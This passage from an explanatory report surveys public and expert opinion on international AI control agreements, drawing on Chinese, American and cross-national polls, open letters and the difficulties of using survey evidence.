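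A larger survey suggests why it may be hard to build support for restraint in China. *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, asked 2,000 adults online to rate 17 threats to China from one to five. Strategic competition with the United States came first, at 3.60, while uncontrolled AGI or superintelligence came thirteenth, at 2.86. Almost four in five thought the United States was trying to contain China. In the race models, a state that fears its rival more than the technology has a reason to keep racing.

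Opinions of the rival can change, however. The Tsinghua researchers showed some respondents a news report before asking them to rate the United States out of 100. The average was 41 among those who read nothing, 48 after a positive report and 35 after a negative one. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026), based mainly on 2,506 Chinese respondents, found that they saw the United States as a threat but thought China could cooperate with it. A Chinese government that wanted an agreement could probably make it more popular. All of these surveys came before the AI break-ins of summer 2026, which may have changed people's minds in either country.

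### Experts and open letters

There is little good evidence of what AI researchers think about a treaty. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. The respondents trusted international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest more than they trusted companies or armies. However, most of those invited did not reply, and researchers who trust the United Nations might still not want it to inspect their laboratories.

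Researchers may be less willing than the public to accept bans. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 66% of AI researchers disagreed with government bans on AI that has experiences of its own, compared with 41% of the public. A researcher could oppose such a ban, though, and still support one on superintelligence. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collected statements by experts in both countries and found some shared concerns about safety. But it leaves out experts who never spoke publicly, and Chinese experts may not feel free to disagree with their government.

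Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the former national security adviser Susan Rice all signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, which shows that people who agree on little else can agree on this. But we cannot use an open letter to estimate what share of a population agrees, because the signatories chose themselves and nobody counted the people who saw the statement and declined. A poll of a thousand people can estimate that share if the pollster chooses them well, or at least corrects for the kinds of people who are missing.

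Survey results can depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. Two surveys used the exact wording of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in 2023, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did a year later.

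### From answers to agreements

Support for a policy often falls when people learn its drawbacks. In 2018, most Americans said they would pay an extra dollar a month on their electricity bill to fight climate change, but most said they would not pay ten. The AI polls mostly leave out the drawbacks. Someone who wants to wait until AI is safe may be thinking of two years, but the MIRI draft allows for a wait of decades and would also involve inspections and the loss of useful technology.

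Public support for a global policy can survive, however, even when the policy would cost people's own countries money. *Public international redistribution in high income countries* (2025) describes experiments by Fabre and colleagues on such a policy, a global climate scheme, in the United States and four western European countries. In one test, respondents said only how many policies on a list they supported, so nobody could tell whether the climate scheme was among them. This privacy did not change support, which suggests that people had not been pretending to be generous. Sharing a technological lead with a rival is still harder than sharing money with poorer countries.

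Few people have thought much about global control of AI, so a survey may record an opinion they formed while reading the question. The Maryland researchers try to reduce this problem by giving respondents arguments to consider before they answer. But a real treaty debate would be much longer and nastier, with companies and foreign governments spending money to change people's minds.

Public opinion also restrains some governments more than others. China's leaders do not face competitive elections. Trump has to consider voters, and 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI in October 2026, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so unhappy voters had no obvious alternative. An American treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block one that most of the public wants. Support for world government is strongest in countries such as Egypt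 and Kenya, which have no frontier AI companies to restrain.

Public opinion may matter more for keeping an agreement than for making one. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules that match what citizens want are more likely to last. In the Intelligence Rising war games, a new American president often abandoned a deal made by the other political party. Democrats and Republicans were only one to six points apart on the AI Policy Institute's main safety questions, so a real president who did this might be abandoning a deal that voters in both parties supported.
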